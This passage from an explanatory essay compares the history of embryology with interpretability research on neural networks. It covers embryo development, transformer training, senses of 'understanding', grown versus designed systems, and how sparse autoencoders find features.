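# What the history of embryology suggests about understanding trained neural networks

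## How embryos develop, how networks are trained, and what it means to understand either

Embryology is the branch of biology that studies how a fertilized egg becomes an animal. Interpretability, a much younger branch of artificial intelligence research, tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by looking inside it. Both fields face the difficulty of understanding grown systems, whose working parts arise from a process such as development, evolution or training and were not specified by a designer. For example, nobody planned a frog's nervous system or wrote the rules by which a chatbot completes a sentence.

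Biologists have been trying to understand embryos for far longer than researchers have been trying to understand neural networks. They took well over a century to get from describing embryos to explaining parts of how embryos work. Along the way they catalogued parts, removed them, moved them, broke genes at random and traced which cells descended from which. These methods have close counterparts in interpretability, so the history is indirect evidence on whether people can understand trained networks, by which methods, and how fast. Using this evidence requires some vocabulary from both fields and some care with the word "understand".

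### From egg to body

A frog egg is a single cell with more than 1.6 million times the volume of an ordinary frog cell, according to figures in LibreTexts' *Frog Embryology*. Its upper half is dark, and its lower half is pale and full of yolk. When a sperm enters, the egg's outer layer rotates about 30 degrees relative to the material inside. This rotation determines which side of the egg will become the animal's back, normally the side opposite where the sperm entered.

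The egg then divides into two cells, four, eight and so on. The embryo does not grow during these divisions, so its cells get smaller, and by the next day it is a hollow ball of thousands of cells. It relies entirely on molecules that the mother left in the egg until it has about 4,000 cells, when its own genes come into use.

A gene is a stretch of DNA. To use one, a cell copies it into messenger RNA, a step called transcription, and in most cases builds a protein from the copy. Nearly all the cells of an embryo carry the same genes, so a nerve cell differs from a gut cell mainly in which genes are active. Transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA near a gene and raise or lower its transcription, control much of this activity. Since transcription factors are also products of genes, genes can switch one another on and off. A set of genes linked in this way is a gene regulatory network,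 which biologists draw as a wiring diagram or write as equations.

*Early Amphibian Development* (Gilbert, 2000) describes how the frog transcription factor VegT helps an uneven egg turn into different kinds of cell. The mother deposits the messenger RNA for VegT at the bottom of the egg, and the bottom cells inherit it as the egg divides. Those cells go on to form the gut, and they secrete signals that cause the cells above them to become the tissue from which muscle, bone and blood arise. A signal here is usually a protein that one cell releases and another detects with a receptor, after which the receiving cell changes which genes it transcribes. An embryonic cell's fate is the kind of cell that it and its descendants will become.

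The next stage is gastrulation, a large rearrangement in which cells move from the surface to the inside through a small opening. It leaves the embryo with three layers. The outer one (ectoderm) gives rise to skin and the nervous system, the middle one (mesoderm) to muscle, bone and blood, and the inner one (endoderm) to the lining of the gut and lungs. A patch of cells near the opening, called the organizer, causes the ectoderm above it to form nervous tissue instead of skin. That strip of ectoderm rises into two folds, which fuse into a tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Elsewhere, cells become muscle cells, blood cells and other types. The tadpole hatches with no more organic matter than the egg had.

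The fruit fly begins differently, which has made it easier to study how genes lay out a body. In the first two to three hours its nuclei, the compartments that hold the DNA, divide thirteen times without any membranes forming between them. This leaves roughly 6,000 nuclei around the edge of what is still a single cell, according to *An Essential Role for Zygotic Expression in the Pre-Cellular Drosophila Embryo*. Proteins can therefore spread from one nucleus to the next. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard (2022), in *Developmental genetics with model organisms*, trace the head-to-tail pattern to a hierarchy of transcription factors that starts with molecules from the mother. One of these is the protein Bicoid, whose messenger RNA sits at the head end of the egg and whose concentration falls off exponentially towards the tail. *Bicoid gradient formation and function in the Drosophila pre-syncytial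 blastoderm* notes that researchers dispute whether the protein diffuses into that shape or forms in place from a gradient of its RNA.

The genes a nucleus transcribes depend on how much Bicoid surrounds it. High levels activate certain genes that lower levels do not, so a smooth gradient produces a few broad bands of gene activity. The genes active in those bands, called gap genes, control a second set that turns on in every other segment of the future body, and these in turn control genes that turn on in every segment. By the end, the pattern specifies each cell's position to within one cell diameter, according to *Classification-Based Inference of Dynamical Models of Gene Regulatory Networks*. By then membranes have closed around the nuclei, and signals between cells take over the patterning. At each segment boundary, one row of cells secretes a protein, Hedgehog, that causes the next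 row to secrete another, Wingless, which keeps the first row secreting Hedgehog.

### From random weights to a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it transforms its input. The weights are random before training, as is the output, and they stay fixed after training. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular text into probabilities, so they differ with every text.

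Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, lay out the arithmetic. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. If *h* stands for the lists on entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer does this:

*h′* = *h* + attention(*h*)

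*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which move information from one place in the text to another. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to each token up to that point in the text, and brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately, and often retrieves facts. Both parts only add to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. This total is therefore a sum of contributions from identifiable components, and a researcher can separate it term by term.

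Training adjusts the weights. The developer gives the model an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next token. The loss measures how badly it does: for one token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that has learned nothing, and spreads its bets evenly, has a loss of about 10.8. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to all the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the training program moves the weights a small step the other way:

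new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

This is gradient descent. The program repeats the step a very large number of times, with new text each time, and periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to examine the model at different points in its training. To turn the model into an assistant, developers usually train it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers.

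The training procedure doesn't specify grammar, arithmetic, or when to refuse a request. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability researchers look for what a network has learned in two main forms, features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity in a network that stands for something in its input or output, such as the colour red or words of praise. Barez and colleagues say that a feature for red should appear when red does, and that raising or suppressing it should also change how the model handles red. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation.

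### Five senses of understanding

People who disagree about whether biologists understand embryos, or whether anyone understands language models, often mean different things by "understand." It helps to distinguish five kinds of understanding: description, mechanism, prediction, control and reconstruction.

A description records what is there and in what order it appears, but makes no claim about causes. One example is the fate map, which embryologists make by staining patches of an early frog embryo with dye and later looking where the colour has gone. In the maps Gilbert reports for *Xenopus*, the African clawed frog, most of the future mesoderm lies in the deep layer of cells, while the other two germ layers come from the surface. The counterpart for networks is a timetable of training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Naomi Saphra and Adam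 Lopez showing that a language model's representations of syntax emerge before those of meaning.

A mechanism describes which parts of a system cause what. To find it, researchers generally need a perturbation, a deliberate change to one part made to see what follows. The VegT story depends on a perturbation that Gilbert describes. In 1998, Zhang and colleagues destroyed the mother's VegT messages in frog eggs. The bottom third of the embryo, which normally makes gut, then produced a mixture of ectoderm and mesoderm, and the middle third made skin and nerve instead of mesoderm. Removing or silencing one part of an embryo or a network in this way is called an ablation.

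A well-known mechanism in language models is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. It depends on two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, some pages later, "Ada" again. The earlier head has added to every position a trace of the token just before it, so the position of "Lovelace" carries a trace of "Ada". The later head, working at the second "Ada", gives most of its weight to positions whose trace matches the current token. It therefore finds "Lovelace" and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. A researcher can test this causal account by silencing the earlier head, which should disrupt the copying.

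Prediction means saying what an untried change will do. If the direction in which the egg's contents slip decides where gastrulation starts, then tipping the egg so that gravity drags the heavy yolk another way should move the starting point. When a *Xenopus* egg is turned by 90 degrees, with the sperm's entry point facing up, gastrulation does begin on the side where the sperm entered instead of the opposite side. In machine learning, the standard example is the scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of past training runs. Biderman and colleagues write that, given the size of a model and the computing power available to train it, a scaling law forecasts the final loss with reasonable accuracy, and laboratories use it to plan their runs. But the loss is one overall number, and forecasting it reveals little about which abilities the model will have and nothing about the circuits behind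 them. A scaling law can be accurate without any idea about causes, such as the one behind the frog prediction, so successful prediction is weaker evidence of insight than it may seem.

Control is the ability to produce a chosen outcome. In experiments from the mid-1980s that Gilbert describes, Black and Gerhart let frog eggs go through their normal slippage, then fixed them in gelatin and gently centrifuged them so that the contents flowed back towards the sperm's entry point. Gastrulation started in two places and the eggs developed into conjoined twins. With language models, researchers have found a direction in the activations that they can use to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not show that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal, which may also involve structures that nobody has identified.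 They add that a researcher can find a mechanism, confirm that it is causal, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably, for instance because other parts of the network compensate for the change.

Reconstruction, which means building the thing from its parts, is the most demanding standard. No simple example from either field fully meets it, though both have partial ones. Ultraviolet light can damage a frog egg so that it never starts gastrulation properly. Gimlich and Gerhart (whose 1984 work Gilbert also reports) took three cells from the bottom of a healthy 64-cell embryo, on the side opposite the sperm's entry, and put them into an embryo damaged this way. It then formed a complete back-to-belly axis. The three cells restored what was missing, but the rest of the embryo was already in place, and the cells themselves came from an embryo rather than being made from chemicals.

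The equivalent for networks is a circuit that reproduces a behaviour by itself. Researchers pick a narrow task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received something, and search for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that can perform it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually counts as a success if it recovers the full model's performance on a set of test questions. Here too the parts are ready-made, because training produced the weights inside each head. A stricter test would be to write those weights by hand from the explanation alone and see whether the behaviour appears.

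Biderman and colleagues describe three levels in the science of training: predicting the outcome of a run, intervening during it, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the properties one wants. In their view, each level requires the ones below it. The five senses of understanding used here do not form such a clear order, because people can steer refusal without a full account of it and forecast loss without any account of circuits. Biderman and colleagues also accept that someone could find a good training procedure by searching through enough configurations, without knowing why it works, and they treat all three abilities as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A comparison with embryos therefore cannot treat progress in one sense as progress in another.

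### The route in embryology, by date

- **1828:** Karl Ernst von Baer publishes his comparative study of animal development.
- **1888:** Wilhelm Roux reports killing one of the first two cells of a frog embryo.
- **1891:** Hans Driesch separates the first cells of sea urchin embryos.
- **1924:** Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold publish the transplantation of the organizer.
- **1930s to 1990s:** Biologists search for the organizer's chemical signal.
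- **1980:** Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus publish the first results of the Heidelberg screen for fly mutants.
- **1983:** John Sulston and colleagues complete the cell lineage of the worm *C. elegans*.
- **2002:** Eric Davidson and colleagues publish a gene regulatory network for the sea urchin embryo.
- **2018:** Several groups publish single-cell atlases of gene activity in whole zebrafish and frog embryos.

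## What "grown rather than designed" means, and what in a network corresponds to an embryo

Writers who describe language models as grown draw different conclusions from the word. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the view that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares training to growing a plant. A developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but neither can predict the exact structure that results or easily explain it afterwards. Amodei infers that these models are opaque in a way that ordinary software is not, but he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

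Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far less hopeful. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and Lawfare describes AI systems being "grown, not crafted" as one of the core dangers in their account. In an online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. They guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They add that biologists understand organs far better than AI researchers understand AI, even though biologists can't read out the position of every atom. They attribute this gap partly to biology's age and funding and partly to interpretability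 being hard. But biology has such a long head start that we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap is due to interpretability being hard.

The phrase also appears in arguments for optimism. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* calls language models "grown, not built" but argues that reverse engineering should be possible because anyone with the computer can see every neuron and connection. Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist, likes the metaphor but complains in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that it leaves out what people fail to understand, and why. He says researchers don't know why training a model to predict words gives it other abilities, or which weights carry out which computations.

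### What counts as grown

A system counts as grown if no designer specified its working parts. A working part is identified by what it does, such as the organizer in a frog embryo or an induction head in a language model. A designer specifies a part by choosing it for its job before the system has it. The definition covers where parts came from but not how hard they are to understand, because otherwise any argument from embryos to networks would assume its own conclusion. Whether evolved systems tend to be intelligible, as the researcher John Wentworth argues, is an empirical question.

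A crop bred for yield is grown rather than designed, even though the breeding is deliberate. Each year the breeder sows seed from the best plants, choosing the outcome but not the genes that produce it. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney explain in *The Genomic Code* (2024) why the breeder doesn't need to know those genes. They write that most traits depend on many DNA variants with tiny effects, and that most variants affect several traits. Selection builds up combinations that raise the chosen trait without changing the average of the others.

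A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* also groups crop varieties with trained models, adds most pharmaceutical drugs, and puts planes, bridges and the Linux kernel in a different group. The commenter sorts things by whether people can readily explain why they behave as they do. This differs from sorting them by how they were made, because a chemist may have chosen every atom of a drug whose effect on the body nobody can explain.

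Genetic engineering complicates the crop case, because a plant with one inserted gene is grown but has a designed part. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire compares ordinary training to selective breeding and its own programme to genetic engineering. Goodfire wants to inspect what a model is about to learn from each example and keep only some of it. A model trained that way would still be mostly grown, but developers would have helped determine some of its parts.

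A compiled transformer is designed throughout. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Operations on one position become MLPs, and operations that gather information from several positions become attention heads. One short program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

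fraction at position *i* = (number of x's in positions 1 to *i*) ÷ *i*

For the text "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler first draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, and assigns these to layers so that each comes after whatever it depends on. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, then writes out the weights. For this program the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one indicates whether the current token is an x, and one holds the fraction.

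Researchers use such models to check interpretability tools, because they already know the right explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists one collection of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. It also describes training a network while allowing only weights that correspond to a valid RASP program, which makes the network readable even though it is grown. Lindner and colleagues instead froze a compiled model's weights and used gradient descent to compress its variables into fewer dimensions. Compression removed unneeded variables and made less important ones share dimensions, so training determined the layout of an algorithm that had been designed.

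In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent designs a transformer by writing its weights in code, checking the model's score, and revising, typically for 30 to 50 rounds. The agent may not train the model, and a second agent checks that each change makes sense to a human reader. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 reached full accuracy on new examples. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers *A* and *B*, the agent built a block that replaces the pair with |*A* − *B*| and the smaller of the two, and repeated the block 1,000 times. These networks count as designed because the agent had a purpose for each part when it wrote it. The agent is itself a product of training, but its networks are still designed, just as a machine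 is designed even though its engineer developed from an embryo.

An ordinary language model is partly designed and partly grown. People decided to give it attention heads, chose how many, and had each one add its output to the residual stream. Two of those heads may come to work together as an induction head, which nobody planned. The induction head grows within an architecture that people designed, whereas a frog embryo develops without any designed framework.

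### Three ways to line up the two fields

A neural network changes on two timescales, in its weights during training and in its activations during each run. Either process can be compared to the development of an embryo, which is one reason people who compare the two fields can misunderstand each other. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) contains material for three different ways of matching the two fields. Olah calls it a rough note and warns readers to take all its analogies "with a big grain of salt".

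One way to compare networks with embryos is to treat training as embryonic development, with the random weights as the egg, the checkpoints as the stages and the trained model as the adult. Olah compares people who look inside trained networks to early anatomists performing the first dissections, and says that looking across training gives developmental anatomy. Early embryologists could see eggs, stages and adults clearly, but not what drove each stage into the next. Researchers who train a network know the formula that takes it from one stage to the next, and they have the stages if they saved the checkpoints, but they can't see what the changes amount to.

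This comparison has two weak points. First, an egg comes with a genome and a store of its mother's molecules, whereas random weights contain almost no information about language, so that information has to come from the training text. Second, cells divide, so every part of an adult has a line of ancestor cells, whereas a transformer normally has all its weights from the first step of training.

Another analogy treats training as evolution, the weights as the genome, and each run of the model as development from that genome. Olah writes that training networks "samples alien evolution". Mitchell and Cheney, starting from biology, work out a related idea in more detail. They object to calling the genome a blueprint, since a blueprint has a separate part for each part of the building. They compare it instead to the compressed middle of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress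 pictures of horses, for example, into short lists of numbers and to rebuild pictures from those lists. In their comparison, evolution produces the compressed form over many generations, and development rebuilds each new animal from it.

Mitchell and Cheney also say where the comparison fails. Developers train each new network from scratch, but an animal inherits a finished genome. An embryo has to build the machinery that reads the genome as it develops, while the program that runs a transformer is complete before it starts. Because their paper uses neural networks to explain genomes, it can't serve as independent evidence that we can explain neural networks by comparing them to genomes.

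Under this alignment, the two fields gained access to their material in opposite order. Von Baer and his contemporaries could watch development but did not know that there was a genome, and most of the evolution that produced it has left no record. Interpretability researchers working on an open model have every weight from the first day and can repeat a run at will. But they cannot explain how the weights produce the behaviour, much as someone with only a DNA sequence cannot explain how it produces a frog.

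In the remaining analogy, the trained model corresponds to a gene regulatory network. In the fly, the level of Bicoid sets off a chain of gene activity that ends in a cell's fate. In a language model, the input tokens set the activations in one layer, those activations affect the next layer, and the model eventually produces probabilities for the next token. Mitchell and Cheney describe gene networks in nearly the same terms, with genes as the nodes and the binding strengths between transcription factors and DNA as the weights.

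Olah points to motifs, small wiring patterns that biologists find repeatedly in gene networks. One is the toggle switch, in which two genes suppress each other and each sustains itself. He sees a version of it, with the loop spread over successive layers, in an image network's circuit for recognizing dog heads facing left or right. However, many standard methods for studying motifs assume that each gene connects to few others, and neural networks are usually much more densely connected. Geneticists knew the cell fates and had to discover the genes and connections by experiment. Researchers studying a neural network have the complete wiring from the start, but have to discover which connections matter and what the activity in them represents.

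Different methods from embryology depend on different analogies between neural networks and organisms. Describing parts treats the trained model as an adult animal. Dividing training into stages, or tracing a model's parts back to its training data as biologists trace cells back to their ancestors, treats training as development. A mutant screen breaks genes and looks at what develops, so applying it to a network treats the weights as a genome. Applying models of gene networks treats the trained model as a gene network.

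Removal and transplantation experiments are harder to match to work on neural networks. When Roux killed one cell of a frog embryo, the rest went on developing. If training is development, the equivalent would be to damage a half-trained network and then continue training it. Interpretability researchers more often silence or replace part of a trained model during a single run. That resembles Roux's experiment only if development corresponds to the run, or if the model corresponds to a gene network in operation.

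### Saphra's case for evolution

Naomi Saphra thinks that interpretability should learn from evolutionary biology. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's claim that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, saying that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent. *Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, 2023) uses its title phrase for methods that examine the final model and ignore how it developed. Such methods can mistake a leftover from training for a part the model needs. For example, image classifiers often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but performance improved when researchers prevented them from forming during training.

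Saphra also describes a near miss. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers from many random starting points and found that they fell into clusters that generalized differently. One cluster might have been just an earlier stage of the other, made up of slower runs. Checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, but others became increasingly stuck where they were.

Saphra accepts that gradient descent is not literally evolution, that causal claims still need interventions, and that some simple claims need no history at all. Her practical advice, to repeat an analysis at several checkpoints, fits development even better than evolution, because biologists can watch an embryo from the beginning but can't watch the evolution of frogs that way. The better reason to prefer evolution is that training involves something like selection. Each step favours whatever lowers the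 loss, and a structure that no longer helps may linger if it does little harm. Nothing like the loss guides a frog embryo through gastrulation. Training runs also differ from one another in ways that affect how the models generalize, while healthy frog eggs reliably produce the same body plan. So evolution seems more useful for explaining why a network has the parts it has, and embryology for working out how to study them.

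### A known rule and an opaque product

Unlike embryologists, who could see the product but didn't know the rules that produced it, interpretability researchers know the training rule but can't make sense of the network it produces. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list everything that defines a training process: the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the weights. All four are explicit, and researchers can record every weight and activation during training. They conclude that the obstacle is complexity, because these ingredients interact in ways that are hard to follow. The puzzle predates language models. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observed that researchers know an artificial network's connections, its learning rule and its "entire developmental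 experience", and asked what would count as understanding it.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that the imbalance may be permanent. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They conjecture that the brain's rules of development and learning are likewise far easier to understand than what those rules produce.

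Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. Recognizing objects is even harder to compress because it depends on many particular facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them, but nobody could work this out from a principle. A network that performs well has to store such facts, and a description short enough for a person to grasp must leave most of them out. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks well enough for people to write a powerful network directly, without training it.

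Mehta and colleagues' agents attempted something close to that on a small scale, and their results fit the conjecture. For the algorithmic tasks, the smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. The language tasks took about 190,000, and the results were cruder. The best model for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns, and the agents did worse at recognizing paraphrases than if they had always given the most common answer. A few dozen rounds of revision can't establish what is possible, but Amodei's figures also fit the conjecture. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thinks that even a small one may contain a billion concepts. People can read many of these features one at a time, but nobody could keep the whole list in mind.

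Knowing the training rule also helps less than it might seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels turn at different speeds. The explanation would be correct but would miss how the gears fit together. Embryologists eventually found rules closer to the level of the gears. The rule linking Bicoid levels to gene activity identifies parts and describes what they do, while the formula for gradient descent does neither. Interpretability researchers therefore still have to find rules at this intermediate level, both for training and for the trained model.

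If Lillicrap and Kording are right, embryologists had an easier problem than people who study trained networks. A frog embryo gets most of its information from the egg and doesn't learn its body plan from its surroundings. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit for human DNA at six billion bits, much of it redundant. Success with embryos would give little reason to expect success with networks that have absorbed a large part of what people have written. This objection is strongest if training corresponds to development. If training corresponds to evolution, the contrast is less sharp, because a genome also stores information that a long process gathered from the world, and biologists have had some success in working out what parts of it do.

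## Describing the parts: cells in embryos, neurons and features in networks

For most of its history, embryology was a descriptive science. Embryologists looked at embryos, drew them and put the drawings in order, and many of the regularities they found still hold. Some also inferred causes that turned out to be wrong, and better drawings did little to prevent these mistakes.

### Stages, layers and maps

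A staged series is an ordered set of pictures of one species' development, in which visible features mark each stage. Age in hours is a poor guide to an embryo's stage, because temperature and other conditions change how fast it develops. In 1951 Viktor Hamburger and Howard Hamilton therefore divided chick development into 46 stages, using signs such as the shape of the limbs and the number of somites, the paired blocks of tissue along the back. Laboratories still use these stages to check that they are comparing embryos at the same point in development.

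In 1817 Christian Pander reported the three germ layers in the chick embryo. Von Baer found corresponding layers in other vertebrates, and in 1828 he added the rule that traits shared by a large group appear in the embryo before traits specific to its smaller subgroups. A chick embryo is recognizably a vertebrate before it is recognizably a bird. Von Baer wrote that he had two small embryos in alcohol, had forgotten to label them, and could no longer tell whether they were lizards, birds or mammals. The rule works less well at the very start of development, because the eggs of fish, frogs and chickens differ so much in size and yolk that their earliest embryos look less alike than somewhat later ones.

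Fate maps came a century later, in the 1920s, when Walther Vogt marked amphibian embryos with chips of dyed agar. His maps recorded where each patch goes if nobody interferes. They could not show whether a patch that normally becomes skin was already committed to that fate, or would have become brain if moved elsewhere.

### Good drawings, false mechanisms

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries many naturalists believed in preformation, the idea that the egg or sperm contains a miniature body that only has to grow. Some of their evidence came from excellent observers. Marcello Malpighi, whose chick drawings of the 1670s were far better than any before them, reported the outline of an embryo in an egg that no hen had incubated, though the August heat had probably started its development. Nicolaas Hartsoeker's 1694 picture of a little man crouched inside a sperm is more famous, but he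 offered it as what a better microscope might reveal and didn't say he had seen it.

Preformation also had a decent argument behind it, since nobody could name a force that would shape fluid into a chicken. In the 1760s Caspar Friedrich Wolff watched the chick's gut form as a flat sheet folded into a tube, so the tube could not have been there in miniature from the start. But Wolff could not explain well why the sheet folded, and appealed to an "essential force".

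In 1866, Ernst Haeckel proposed the theory of recapitulation, which says that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors. His best-known plate shows the embryos of eight vertebrates, from fish to human, looking almost identical at first. Some of the likeness is real. Human and fish embryos have similar rows of folds in the throat, which help form gills in fish and become parts of the jaw, ear and larynx in humans. Von Baer had already argued, more accurately, that a human embryo resembles the embryo of a fish and never the adult.

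Haeckel exaggerated the likenesses between embryos, and in an 1868 book he printed one woodcut three times, labelled as a dog, a chick and a turtle. His theory would have failed even with accurate pictures, because he called ancestry the mechanical cause of development, and an ancestor's shape can't fold a sheet of cells. His contemporary Wilhelm His looked for causes in the embryo itself, such as unequal growth that makes a sheet buckle. Both men could see the same folds in the same embryo, so they needed experiments to determine what caused them.

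### Why the cell was a good unit

In 1838 and 1839 Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed that plants and animals consist of cells. Schwann thought new cells formed from fluid, much as crystals do. Robert Remak, who studied dividing cells in embryos, concluded by the early 1850s that cells come only from other cells. Embryologists could then treat the germ layers as sheets of cells descended from the egg.

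Cell theory gave embryologists a unit they could count, sometimes exactly. An adult *C. elegans* hermaphrodite, for example, has 959 nuclei, not counting those of its reproductive cells. Embryologists could also mark a cell to follow its descendants, or move a cell from one embryo to another.

The cell is a good unit because several unrelated tests pick out the same object. A membrane surrounds it, it normally has its own nucleus, it came from the division of another cell, and it can often survive being moved. Exceptions include the early fly embryo, which has thousands of nuclei in one cell, and muscle fibres, which form when cells fuse. The cell is also not the right level for every question, since Bicoid is a molecule and a limb is a collection of tissues. But biologists who prefer different levels still nearly always agree about which cells an embryo has.

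### Neurons, directions and weights

The obvious candidate for such a unit in a transformer is the neuron, one of the many small components inside each MLP. Leaving out a constant, the MLP's contribution to the residual stream at one token is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *aₙwₙ*

Here *a*₁ is the activation of the first neuron, a single number that depends on the text, and *w*₁ is the fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds, multiplied by *a*₁. Barez and colleagues explain that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons a special way of dividing up the layer. This separate treatment is the nearest thing a transformer has to a cell membrane. No such function acts on the residual stream, so its individual coordinates have no special status.

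Researchers lost faith in neurons because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire recounts the history in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

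The usual response was to look for directions instead. A direction is a particular pattern across many coordinates at once, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that a model's activations *h* are roughly a weighted sum of such patterns:

*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + …

Each *φ* is a feature's direction and each *α* is how strongly that feature is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, there are also many more features than coordinates. Only two directions on a flat page can be at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these directions to represent many features with some interference between them, and every neuron would then take part in several. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can also arise when a network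 has more neurons than it needs.

The weights are another candidate. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call them the most natural components for a description that holds in every context, since a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in any text. But features that share the residual stream can have strong connections that do nothing useful. For example, two features that never occur together may still have a large weight between them because their directions overlap. Anyone reading the weights would first have to find the features and then separate the useful connections from the useless ones.

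Some researchers instead split the weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to the original. Linda Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), points out that one such method produced fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, describing the residual stream and describing the MLP neurons require different units.

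### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Since 2023 the most popular unit has been the feature found by a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic researchers had considered preventing polysemanticity by making a network's activity sparser, but they report in the company's online research journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, that they judged this insufficient because of counterexamples. They instead trained a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activations into features.

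A researcher runs a large amount of text through the language model and records the activations *h* at one location. The autoencoder turns each *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one entry per candidate feature, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*z* = *σ*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The function *σ* sets negative values to zero. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of *z* is its strength. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices and both *b* terms to reduce

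loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term measures the error in the copy, and the second adds a penalty for every feature in use. Suppose that *h* is (3, 1) and the autoencoder has one feature for each coordinate. Using both features makes a perfect copy and gives a total of 4*λ*. Dropping the weaker one leaves an error of 1 and gives a total of 1 + 3*λ*. Of these two options, using both gives the lower total when *λ* is below 1, so the researcher's choice of *λ* affects which features appear. Researchers also fix the length of each column of *W*₂. Otherwise, the autoencoder could shrink *z* and lengthen the columns, which would lower the penalty without using fewer features. A common variant, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

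To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and guesses what they have in common. Barez and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of features may almost never activate. A feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. And a feature for "bank" in a small autoencoder may split into separate features for investment banks and river banks in a larger one.

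### Same data, different features

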